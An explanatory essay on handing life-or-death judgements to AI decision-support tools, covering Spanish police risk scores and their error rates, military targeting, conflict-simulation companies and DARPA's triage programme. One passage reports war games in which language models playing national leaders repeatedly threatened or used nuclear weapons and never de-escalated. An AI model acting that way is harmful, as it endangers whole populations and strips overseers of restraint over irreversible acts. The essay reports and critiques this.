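# Delegating life-or-death judgements to AI decision-support systems: accountability and reliance

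## What does it mean to delegate a life-or-death judgement to an AI system?

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives a person a score, a ranking or a recommendation, while the formal decision stays with that person. Armies, police forces and hospitals use such systems for decisions on which someone's life may depend, such as which building to strike, which threatened woman to guard or which patient to treat first. Delegating a judgement to a system means letting it make a judgement that a person would otherwise make, either because a rule assigns the judgement to the system or because people have in practice stopped judging for themselves. Some of these tools run on the newest language models, but at least one in daily use only adds up the scores from a twenty-item questionnaire.

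Imagine a medic at a train crash with thirty casualties and two ambulances. Sensors on the casualties send their pulse, breathing and blood pressure to a tablet, which displays a triage order, the order in which to treat them. The medic may change it, but she has perhaps a minute to decide, and the man ranked nineteenth is screaming.

A military analyst can be in much the same position. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an example in which analysts ask for targets in an area, and software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options. When the target prepares to move, the software produces a new plan using forces already in the area, but the available munition has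 a larger blast radius. The officers and their military lawyer must weigh the risk of the target escaping against the added danger to people nearby.

The police case is real. In January 2025 a woman named Lina told police in the Spanish town of Benalmádena that her former partner was threatening her. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, her case went into VioGén, the risk-assessment software of the Spanish police, which has 35 questions and put her at "medium" risk. Medium meant a police follow-up within 30 days; "high" would have meant one within a week, and "extreme" means protection around the clock. A court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested the former partner. (VioGén then had five levels. A 2025 protocol removed the lowest, as Spain's Ministry of Territorial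 Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) announced.)

The medic, the analyst and the police officer all receive an answer they did not work out themselves. They may reject it, but they have little time or means to check it.

### From data to action

A model produces an output from data, the output appears on a screen or in a report, a person uses it to make a decision, and the decision leads to an act. Much of the judging happens before the person who decides sees anything. The clearest documented example is the EPV, a twenty-item questionnaire that police in the Basque Country have used since 2009 to score men who have been reported. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) traces it from its origins to the courtroom.

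Psychologists built the EPV questionnaire from data on 1,081 men whose partners had reported them to the Basque police in 2005 and 2006. The data do not include men whom nobody reported. The psychologists started with 58 features drawn from clinical experience, earlier research and police suggestions, and kept the 20 that best separated severe from less severe cases. They did not test any others. Valdivia and her co-authors describe a woman, María, whose former husband stalked her and her daughter, walking around their house and buzzing the entryphone. The questionnaire did not cover this, and he scored as low risk, although the judge who read the file thought the risk was high.

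The police also decided which of the 1,081 men were severe cases, putting 269 in the severe group and 812 in the other. Engineers call this labelling, and it determines what the score can mean. The labels here record how police officers judged violence the men had already committed. A judge can therefore read a high score as a sign that a man resembles those the police classed as severe, but not as a forecast that he will kill.

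Each new case requires further judgement, because an officer must turn a woman's account into a series of "present" and "not present" answers for VioGén to work. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the Eticas Foundation doubts that this goes as cleanly as the design assumes, given the state many women are in when they report.

The EPV's answers add up to a score, and someone must also set the threshold at which a case counts as severe. Its designers proposed 10, as a "reasonable equilibrium" between missing dangerous men and wrongly labelling too many others. This is a moral choice about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one attacker, and the designers made it before seeing the cases it would apply to.

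Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that software for ranking targets also influences which potential targets the user sees and dwells on. A person may never look at a building ranked four-hundredth. The information shown with a score matters too. Basque judges receive the EPV score with no explanation of how it was produced, and some must decide on protective measures within an hour. One judge told Valdivia and colleagues about repeated, failed attempts to find out what a score was based on.

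### Measuring the errors

A tool that sorts cases into "alarm" and "no alarm" can be right in two ways and wrong in two. A true positive is an alarm about a case that really is severe, and a false positive is an alarm about one that is not. A false negative is a severe case that raised no alarm; a true negative is a harmless case that the tool rightly passed over. Sensitivity is the share of severe cases that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of non-severe cases that do not. Neither answers the question of the officer who has an alarm in front of her and wants to know whether to believe it. For that she needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be true:

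positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

At the EPV's cutoff of 10, Valdivia and colleagues count 129 true positives, 140 false negatives, 151 false positives and 661 true negatives. Sensitivity is 48% (129 of 269), so the tool misses more than half of the severe cases. Specificity is 81%. The positive predictive value is 46% (129 of 280), so fewer than half of the cases it flags are severe. Moving the cutoff reduces one type of error but increases the other.

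| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Severe cases missed (of 269) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65% | 65% | about 38% | about 94 |
| 10 | 48% | 81% | 46% | 140 |
| 12 | 29% | 94% | about 62% | about 191 |

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. At the cutoff of 10, the EPV classifies 73% of cases correctly, but calling every man non-severe would be right in 75% of cases and protect nobody. The figures probably also overstate the EPV's performance, since they come from the same 1,081 cases that the psychologists used to choose the questions.

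Positive predictive value also depends on how common the danger is. A quarter of the men in the Basque sample were severe cases. Suppose the same tool were used, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 10,000 men of whom only 100 were severe cases. It would flag 48 of them, along with about 1,840 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in forty would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to a system that searches a city for a small number of fighters, and a claim that it is "90% accurate" means little unless one knows how rare the fighters are.

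### Support, autonomy and the loop

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system does not carry out the attack. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to a death. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are largely limits that people set beforehand on the type of target, the area and the duration, together with some means of stopping the weapon. With decision support, safety depends on whether the user can challenge or discard a bad output.

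In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish between decision-support software that describes what is there, software that predicts what may happen and software that prescribes what to do, and note that many systems combine these functions. They are also wary of the word "support", because it presupposes that using the system strengthens the human.

Specialists commonly describe human involvement in terms of a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human off the loop, or out of it, the machine needs no human involvement after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the semi-autonomous, human-supervised and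 autonomous weapons of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The match is loose. A "fire and forget" missile counts as a human-in-the-loop weapon because a person chose its target, although no one approves anything after launch. For such reasons, a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, suggests dropping the loop language, which it says gives a false impression of continuous oversight.

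One also cannot tell a system's category from the machine alone. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. A change of orders could quickly make the drone an autonomous weapon.

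Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems that are not part of a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this a serious omission and attribute the general neglect of these systems to a presumption that a tool that only provides information leaves human judgement intact. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a rushed revision would curtail commanders' ability to exercise their own judgement.

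### Delegation by rule and by habit

Delegation is formal when a law, an order or a setting such as "auto-fire" gives the decision to the machine. It can also happen without anyone ordering it. Spanish police officers need not accept VioGén's risk rating, but a 2014 study cited by the BBC found that they accepted it 95% of the time. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes software so entangled with police work that its recommendations are hard to distinguish from the officers' decisions. It gives the example of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated at low risk in 2022. Police accepted the rating, she went home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death.

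An acceptance rate of 95% does not by itself prove that anything is wrong, since the ratings could be right 95% of the time and officers could be overruling the other 5%. The rate has to be read alongside evidence of whether officers reject the wrong ratings, but the criminologist Juan Jose Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police and courts use the tool. At least one judge in Málaga, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, reports departing from it in both directions.

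Reliance on an AI system means acting on its advice, and it is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when the person could have known it was wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give machine advice more weight than it deserves or to stop looking for other evidence. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement, which can also lead to deaths. A human in the loop may be prone to either, so the idea of meaningful human control demands more than a formal right to approve the outcome. The person must also have the time, information and power to change it.

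When the advice is wrong, four notions that people treat as one in everyday speech can apply separately. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the harm, as a faulty sensor or a mistyped answer can. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for it, which normally requires some knowledge and control. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for damages. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and to face consequences for it.

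In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan that involved no AI. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Several people and at least one piece of equipment contributed to this, but Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. If a target-recognition system whose workings he could not question had replaced the snipers, that statement would be harder to accept at face value. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no human can fairly take the blame for a harm to which a machine contributed.

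### Why these judgements are hard to automate

Software does best when there is a right answer, the answer becomes known soon, and mistakes do little harm. Life-or-death judgements tend to meet none of these conditions.

Sometimes there is a right answer, but the facts needed to reach it are hidden. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. More data may well help in that case, but Ramos concludes that computers cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, however much data they get. His own story supports a weaker claim, since well-trained people with good equipment misread the scene, and he concedes that software able to flag contradictions between sensor feeds might have changed the outcome.

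Accurate prediction does not help where people disagree about what ought to happen. A medic who knows every casualty's exact chances may still have to choose between treating the worst injured and saving the greatest number. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to verify their targets, take precautions for civilians and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It does not set a figure for "excessive". A programmer who needs one has to invent it or infer it from commanders' past decisions, which may have been wrong.

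Feedback is also poor because the decision changes the outcome that would have tested it. Suppose VioGén rates a woman as high risk, the police guard her, and nothing happens. Either the rating was wrong or the protection worked. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads research on gender violence at Spain's interior ministry, told the BBC that police protection substantially lowers the probability of further violence. If he is right, the cases where the system did the most good will look like false alarms in the data. Similarly, when a patient dies after waiting, there is no evidence of what earlier treatment would have done, and a strike may destroy the evidence of who was in the building.

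Errors in life-or-death judgements are also permanent. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can reconsider next month, and it mostly wants its decisions to be good on average over many loans. Later successes do not make up for the harm to a person left unprotected because of a wrong score. People usually handle an irreversible choice by waiting to find out more, but when a casualty is bleeding or a woman's attacker has a key to her home, waiting is also irreversible.

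## What do AI tools for resolving conflicts claim to learn from data about people?

People who try to end wars rarely have to decide within a minute, but they get even worse feedback than police officers do, because a peace process can take years to fail. Several companies and charities now offer them software. Some of it only sorts the opinions people submit to public consultations, but CulturePulse, a US–Slovak company, claims it can build a virtual copy of a society and test policies on it. In August 2023 it signed a five-month contract with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) to model the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

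The company's founders, Justin Lane and F. LeRon Shults, described the project to WIRED that November. Lane called it a digital twin, a computer model meant to behave like a particular real thing, in this case a society in conflict. More exactly, it is an agent-based model, which simulates many artificial individuals, or agents, that follow rules and influence one another. The company's models can draw on more than 80 categories for each agent, including anger, anxiety, morality, family, finances and racism. Greek Reporter, retelling the story, wrote that the UN model would eventually include each of the 15 million people in Israel and the Palestinian territories. WIRED then amended its article to clarify that the project was smaller than some of the company's earlier ones.

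The founders promised that the UN could use their models to see what a policy would do before trying it on real people, and said the models were over 95% accurate. Shults also said that "the model is not designed to resolve the situation" but to give insight into policies and communication strategies, and Lane doubted that any single AI system could ever solve such a complex problem.

### How to build an artificial society

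Social scientists have long used agent-based models. In the best-known early example, Thomas Schelling showed that simulated people with only a small preference for living near others like themselves can end up in heavily segregated neighbourhoods.

CulturePulse has not published how its UN model works, but Shults and Lane co-wrote a detailed account of a forerunner. In *A Generative Model of the Mutual Escalation of Anxiety Between Religious Groups*, Shults, Gore and colleagues (2018) simulated a majority and a minority to find out when fear between two groups becomes self-reinforcing.

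The modellers begin by giving each agent an anxiety level between 0 and 1, a circle of friends within its own group, and thresholds for how severe a threat must be before the agent notices it. Two more numbers describe the agent's religiosity: how readily it attributes events to supernatural beings, and how committed it is to its group's rituals. Instead of measuring these values in real people, the modellers drew them, along with the severity of the threats, from a type of probability distribution that needs only a minimum, a maximum and what they call an "inspired guess" at the most common value.

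Next come the rules. At each step an agent may face a natural disaster, a predator, a threatening member of the other group or a member of the other group who seems to carry a disease. The two human threats can arise only when someone from the other group is nearby. After each threat the program updates the agent's anxiety:

new anxiety = old anxiety + αβ(λ − old anxiety)

Here α is always 0.05. If the agent notices the threat, β and λ are both 1; if it does not, β is 0.1 and λ is 0. If an agent's anxiety is 0.40, a threat that it notices raises this to 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.43, while one that it misses lowers it to 0.40 − 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.398. Undoing the effect of one noticed threat therefore takes about fifteen updates without another. An agent whose anxiety passes a further threshold looks for equally anxious members of its own group and joins them in a ritual, which calms them and makes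 them more religious.

The researchers ran this program 20,000 times for 250 steps each, varying the sizes of the groups and the strength of the threats. Anxiety was rising in at least one group during 24% of the steps. Most often it rose only in the minority, whose members run into the other group more often. The longest periods in which both groups grew more anxious occurred only when the majority made up no more than 70% of the population and both kinds of human threat were, on average, strong enough for agents to notice. These conditions did not hold together in the periods when only one group grew more anxious. In other words, two groups of similar size will frighten each other if they meet often and find each other frightening. Shults and his co-authors acknowledge that this may look trivial, but argue that emergent behaviour often seems obvious once someone has explained it.

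To make such a program a twin of a real place, the modellers must adjust it until its output resembles the historical record. For a later model of Northern Ireland, CulturePulse condensed more than 50 million news articles into 80 aspects of culture, psychology and morality, according to Leonard's *New A.I. research finds the Good Friday Agreement failed* (2023). Lane also spent months interviewing people involved in the violence there, including members of paramilitary groups on both sides. For the UN project, the founders spent about a week in Israel and the West Bank, gathering information from UN officials and charities. They had hoped to visit Gaza too, but could not get permission in advance.

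Once a model is fitted, the modellers can test a policy by changing one condition, such as the level of prosperity or security, running the simulation many more times and comparing the results. Shults told WIRED that this gets at causes, whereas ordinary statistics gives only correlations. He is right within the artificial society, because the modellers know every rule and can change one thing at a time. But they also wrote those rules, and the 2018 paper names as its largest concern of this kind that many sets of assumptions can produce the same outcome. Two models could reproduce the same thirty years of history and still give opposite predictions about whether a new checkpoint would calm a district or inflame it. The 2018 model also leaves out politicians who stir up religious groups, a large omission for anyone who wants to understand Northern Ireland.

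Even one model can yield different advice depending on who summarises it. *Employing Multi-Agent AI to Model Conflict and Cooperation in Northern Ireland* (O'Lone, Gantley and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the later model, anxiety and perceived moral authority are the main drivers of conflict, and fairness and sadness are the main drivers of cooperation. *Sustainable Altruism* (Shults, Lane and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top two predictors of conflict in the same project are the number of values that people in the society discuss and the gap between the two groups' beliefs about those values. It suggests encouraging people to discuss more values. Both summaries may be true because the model is complicated, but a civil servant in Belfast would act differently after reading each. Sadness also normally predicts conflict. The team interpreted its opposite role in Northern Ireland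 as a sign that both sides recognise their shared suffering. This is plausible, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the result and would need new data to test it.

### What became of the UN model

UNDP told reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) that it had bought services worth $113,000 under a contract that ended in December 2023. It described the work as an "exploratory exercise" to model what influences conflict and cooperation between Israelis and Palestinians, and said the analysis did not progress because of the war. UNDP denied using CulturePulse's technology. The reporters found no record of the project on UNDP's transparency portal, and CulturePulse did not answer their repeated requests to discuss its products.

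The founders give a somewhat different account. Shults and colleagues write that in the autumn of 2023 they developed a prototype, the Palestine-Israel Virtual Outlook Tool, with regular feedback from UNDP staff and from Palestinian and Israeli civil society groups. They say that other parties working on the conflict, whom they do not name, are using more advanced digital twins that drew on this work. They withhold the details for security and privacy reasons.

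These accounts are consistent if UNDP paid for a prototype and never used it. The company profile on Lane's website, which carries a 2026 copyright date, is harder to reconcile with them. It still says CulturePulse built a model for the United Nations with roughly 15 million agents, each with more than 80 attributes. Neither UNDP's statement nor the founders' paper mentions a model of that size.

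UNDP kept some ties with CulturePulse. It commissioned a model of trust between communities in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the company's founders worked on in 2024. UNDP's background paper on CulturePulse's earlier work, *Simulating Sustainable Societies* (2024), recommends such tools only if they are empirically validated and local people help to build them.

### What "95% accurate" could mean

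The founders' 95% figure is hard to test because nobody has defined it. WIRED reports it as a "clinical accuracy of over 95 percent confidence", while Greek Reporter describes a 95% "correlation" with real-world results. Accuracy is the share of predictions that come true, confidence describes the reliability of a statistical procedure, and correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A forecast of monthly riots could correlate perfectly with the real figures and still be ten times too high every month. Another company, Artificial Societies, simulates audiences for marketing. Its *Simulate high value audiences* advertises a figure of 95% for "distribution accuracy against human self-replication", which seems to compare simulated answers with how well people reproduce their own.

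Little published evidence supports CulturePulse's figure. The 2018 paper says that its results cannot explain or forecast specific outbreaks of anxiety between groups, and its model does not simulate violence. But the University of Oxford's press release, *AI systems shed light on root cause of religious conflict* (2018), said that the findings apply to any occurrence of religious violence, and that anxiety led to violence in 20% of the scenarios, a figure that does not appear in the paper's results. In a 2025 paper, the founders wrote that they had validated this model with data from Northern Ireland and from the 2002 riots in the Indian state of Gujarat, "with over 98% accuracy". The 2018 paper discusses both conflicts as examples, but its results do not compare the simulation with data from either, and the 2025 paper does not explain how the founders arrived at the accuracy figure.

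Even if a 98% figure like this were real, it would measure how well the model reproduces the past, and modellers with enough adjustable settings can reproduce almost any past. A harder test is to publish forecasts in advance and count how many turn out right and wrong. According to WIRED, Lane's model predicted that Brexit measures would lead to more paramilitary activity in Northern Ireland, and within months they did. One correct forecast does not give a success rate without a list of the forecasts that failed. Shults and colleagues list studies comparing simulated predictions with real policy outcomes as future work.

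Suppose a tool really did have a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, and that mass violence breaks out in 2% of months. In 1,000 months, the tool will flag 19 of the 20 outbreaks, but also 5% of the 980 peaceful months, which is 49 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is 19 ÷ (19 + 49), or about 28%.

| Share of months with an outbreak | True alarms per 1,000 months | False alarms per 1,000 months | Share of alarms that are true |
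|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5 | about 50 | 9% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

An alarm that is right 28% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated danger from one in fifty to more than one in four. That may well justify sending observers or telephoning community leaders, but it would be a poor basis for moving a village. It is also hard to check whether the tool is as good as its makers say, because observing one region for 1,000 months would take 83 years. Someone who watched a single region for five years would expect to see about one outbreak and three false alarms, far too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 60%. Researchers can pool many regions to get more cases, but this tests how well the tool works on average, and a mediator wants to know how well it works in her own region.

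### Timing, advice and consultation

Other tools claim less, and more of what they do can be checked. Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, tries to identify when a peace deal has become acceptable to both sides. It relies on political scientist I. William Zartman's theory of "ripeness". In Didi's version, both sides must lose confidence in winning and see a way out of the fighting at about the same time. The company started with a language model, software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, and trained it on language from the years before the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland. It now applies machine learning to Israeli and Palestinian news to detect shifts in feeling about peace.

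One successful peace process is a small sample. To learn which signs distinguish a ripe moment from an unripe one, a program also needs cases in which the same signs appeared but the talks collapsed. Some experts criticise the theory itself, telling the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that ripe moments tend to come when people are exhausted, and that exhausted people accept bad deals that leave the causes of the war in place. Didi's founder, Shawn Guttman, replies that the tool can help create such moments by showing peace activists whether they are changing minds.

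Didi's theory is about two sides, so it needs data on both, but in December 2024 its Palestinian model was not yet in use. Guttman explained that language models worked better in Hebrew than in Arabic and that Didi had gathered less material from Palestinian media. The war had also killed more Palestinian journalists and media workers than any other modern conflict, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, so less was being written where the fighting was worst. The company has since made progress. Guarguaglini, in *The ‘ripeness theory’ to promote peace in Israel and Palestine by Didi*, reports after a 2025 interview that the platform covers 60 Hebrew and 30 Arabic news sources. These counts don't show whether the Arabic sources are as good a guide to Palestinian opinion as the Hebrew ones are to Israeli opinion.

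Akord.ai is a chatbot about Sudan. Conflict Dynamics International, a non-profit, trained it on 1,500 documents, with a focus on past peace agreements, and has made the training data public. It is mainly for young Sudanese who want to contribute to peacebuilding but have no access to the small circle of people who know how earlier negotiations went. It seems useful as a reference library, and negotiators told the Bureau so.

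The chatbot can also suggest political arrangements, and its recommendations reflect the views of its maker, Conflict Dynamics International. The organisation promotes "political accommodation", an approach built on power-sharing and compromise. Jonas Horner, who has worked on past Sudanese negotiations, argues that armed groups helped cause the present war by fighting for a place in negotiations so that they would be accommodated. If he is right, a chatbot that learns from past agreements will tend to recommend what has already failed. The Bureau also found that the chatbot gave only shallow answers about why those agreements broke down. Akord.ai's team accepts that there is a risk, wants more data and feedback from Sudanese users, and says that nobody should depend on the tool entirely. More data may not help much, though, if it comes from other agreements that generals ignored after diplomats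 signed them.

Any adviser relies on a theory of how to make peace. A human mediator who believes in power-sharing will recommend it, but the parties can ask her why, and they probably know her reputation. A young activist who asks an AI tool for advice may mistake its answer for a neutral summary of what works.

In Libya and Yemen, the UN used AI more modestly, to find where different groups agreed and disagreed. It invited people to give their opinions and ask questions online, and language models then analysed the responses. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organisations, does something similar with the company Remesh. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* describes online conversations in which participants write statements in their own words and language and vote on statements by others, while algorithms search for shared values and divisions. *Using Collective Dialogues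 and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) presents a case study of the method with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The alliance held three sessions with separate groups in 2024 before bringing them together.

Such a tool uses people's own statements, so it does not have to infer what they think. The software can still group statements badly or lose a minority view in a summary, but anyone with the original statements can find the mistake. The weak point is that participants may not represent the wider public. Agreement among peacebuilders does not show that their societies agree, and an online consultation misses people who are offline or afraid to write. The alliance also runs polls and dialogues with representative samples of the Israeli and Palestinian publics, which partly addresses this problem.

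### Simulated people

Language models have also changed how researchers build artificial societies. Instead of writing rules such as the anxiety formula by hand, researchers can describe a person to a language model and ask what that person would do. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes a design that starts with a set of invented people whose ages, incomes and other characteristics match the target population. A language model receives each person's description along with a proposed policy and generates that person's behaviour. A calibration layer, a mapping learned from data, then adjusts the resulting probabilities, because the model's answers may sound plausible without being reliable estimates of what real people will do.

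Columbia DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025) describes a test of how well AI can imitate individual people. Researchers had more than 2,000 people in the United States answer over 500 questions each about their personality, finances, opinions and reasoning, and built a digital twin of each person from the answers. Across 19 domains, the twins captured some of the relative differences between people, but there were limits to how faithfully they reproduced each person. A model of Gaza or Darfur would have no comparable questionnaires to draw on, and it would be simulating people in situations that the questionnaires never covered.

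*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a test at the United Nations University of two simulated characters: Amina, a refugee in a camp in Chad, and Abdalla, a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in Sudan's war. A language model generates their replies, using material about their culture and circumstances that other AI programs have collected. An aid worker could use Abdalla to rehearse a difficult conversation, much as diplomats rehearse with a colleague who plays the other side. Asking Amina what refugees need is harder to justify, because aid workers can ask real refugees.

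Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had language models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. According to the university's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns, wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and that the models launched strategic strikes three times.

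Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the game offered eight de-escalation options, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. It also reports that when one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated 25% of the time, presumably by using less force than before without conceding anything.

Small changes in the situation greatly changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and tended to lose them, but Payne says in Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* that it became "utterly ruthless" when it faced a deadline. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne's paper on the games, reproduces passages in which Claude plays a declining great power. In one, it reasons that its rival will accept higher risks, and backs down. In another,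 it reasons that a declining power must not look weak, and chooses an expanded nuclear campaign. Both arguments read well, and an official who saw only one might find it convincing.

Payne reads the results as confirming the view of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. That seems too strong, because the models have almost certainly learned from decades of writing about nuclear strategy, much of it in Kahn's terms, which would help explain why they reason as he did. The games also don't show what a model would recommend to a president who asked for advice, since the models played the leaders themselves and nobody could overrule them. Human players escalate in war games too, and without seeing them in the same 21 crises, it is hard to conclude that the models are worse. Newer models have since replaced all three. The games do give a reason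 to distrust simulations in which language models stand in for governments or armed groups, because a planner who used one to test a peace proposal might learn more about the literature on deterrence than about the other side.

### Inner states and consent

The model's agents have levels of anger and anxiety, but it is unclear how anyone could learn these from the news. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Bureau that the attempt is "pseudoscience". She said that even software that perfectly detected the outward signs of an emotion would not detect what a person feels. CulturePulse did not reply to the Bureau, but its founders have partly addressed the question in other statements. They say that they build on tested psychological theories and do not rely on machine learning alone, and that when an interview suggests a new motive, they look for laboratory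 evidence before adding it to the model.

Gebru's objection is decisive against any claim to read an individual's mind, but less so against a claim about populations. Angry words in newspapers might become more common before riots whether or not they reveal what any reader feels. But such a model measures anger in newspapers, which depends on editors, owners and censors, and it is useful only if it has a record of successful warnings. *Harnessing the potential of human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence for risk anticipation* (Oliva and McQuinn, 2023), a paper for UNDP, describes a test in which weapons experts helped to train software to recognise types of weapon in photographs from Ukraine. If the software mistakes one launcher for another, an expert can look at the photograph and correct it, but there is no equivalent way to check an estimate of a society's anxiety.

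Oliva and McQuinn also warned of "surveillance humanitarianism" and of relying on technology in ways that reduce the power of affected communities. Their paper appeared in August 2023, the month UNDP signed its contract with CulturePulse. When the project became public, Lee, in *Failing on Gaza Guterres' UN Wastes Public Money on CulturePulse*, accused the company of invading the privacy of every resident of Israel, Gaza and the West Bank. The accusation goes further than the evidence supports. The founders describe their sources as news articles, interviews and information from officials and charities, and an artificial person with plausible characteristics need not be based on any real person's records.

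The lack of consent is a stronger objection. Shults praised the artificial society because it allows experiments that would be unethical on real people. But if officials act on the results, real people live with the consequences, and nobody asked them whether the agents represent them fairly. The founders' answer is to involve local groups in building the model. Shults and colleagues ask who gets to take part and who is left out, but they leave the question open. In the Palestinian case, part of the answer is that the modellers never reached Gaza.

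A model used to find ways to reduce conflict may also be used to find ways to increase it. The founders acknowledge this, and Lane compared AI to a gun in The Recursive's *Can AI Help Us Stop World Conflicts?*. They want modellers to discuss openly what each user hopes to achieve, but this will do little to stop users who lie about their aims.

### How close these tools come to a decision

None of the peace tools has a role like that of VioGén, whose ratings determine how soon the Spanish police check on a threatened woman. UNDP denies having used CulturePulse's technology in its Israeli-Palestinian work, and Akord.ai mainly gives people information. Amirtha reports in *AI is supercharging war. Could it also help broker peace?* that grassroots groups in Israel use Didi's data to choose which media to target and when to hold protests, while its use by negotiators is still a hope. Whether any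 of these tools' outputs affects who lives or dies also depends on a mediator, the warring parties, their foreign backers and whether fighters obey an order to stop.

That distance makes a sudden disaster unlikely, but it would also hide a slow one. A mediator might hold back a ceasefire proposal for a month because an index indicates that the moment is not ripe. People would die in that month, and nobody would ever know whether the parties would have signed. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* describes mediation teams as small, short of time and short of secure analytical support, so they have good reason to want such an index and few means of checking it. Gebru warns of automation bias among the people who use such systems. Lane wants his next tool to deliver in 18 hours results that used to take 18 months, but the fieldwork needed to check those results would still take as long as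 before.

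## Can an AI system be made to decide as a trusted person would?

CulturePulse set out to model whole societies. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, is funding a narrower effort to build software that makes the choices a particular medic or surgeon would make. The programme, In the Moment, has so far concentrated on triage.

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), starts from a problem with testing. Engineers usually test a system by comparing its answers with the right ones. This works for photographs of dogs, because people agree on what a dog looks like. But experienced medics with the same facts may disagree about whom to treat first, so there are no agreed right answers to test against. DARPA proposed using trusted people as the standard. Researchers would measure how these people decide, build software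 that decides in the same way, and find out whether others would delegate decisions to it. Trust in this programme means a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, names risk tolerance and rule following among the traits that might earn such trust, whereas engineers normally look at error rates.

The programme aims to go beyond decision support. Its 2022 call rules out any approach that needs a person in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions. The call describes soldiers with little medical training relying on software modelled on a group of expert medics. It also describes a colonel, a trauma surgeon who runs a field hospital. She tunes the software to her own priorities and then lets it run triage without her. She would probably still have to answer for its decisions, which is why DARPA thinks the software must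 match her priorities closely.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

The programme describes a person by a few "attributes", each with a number. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the programme's evaluation team and its partners, lists four. Merit focus is how far someone favours patients who are not to blame for what happened, and affiliation focus is how far they favour patients from their own military unit. Personal safety is the weight a medic gives to her own survival in danger, and "search or stay" is her tendency to look for more casualties instead of continuing to treat those she has found.

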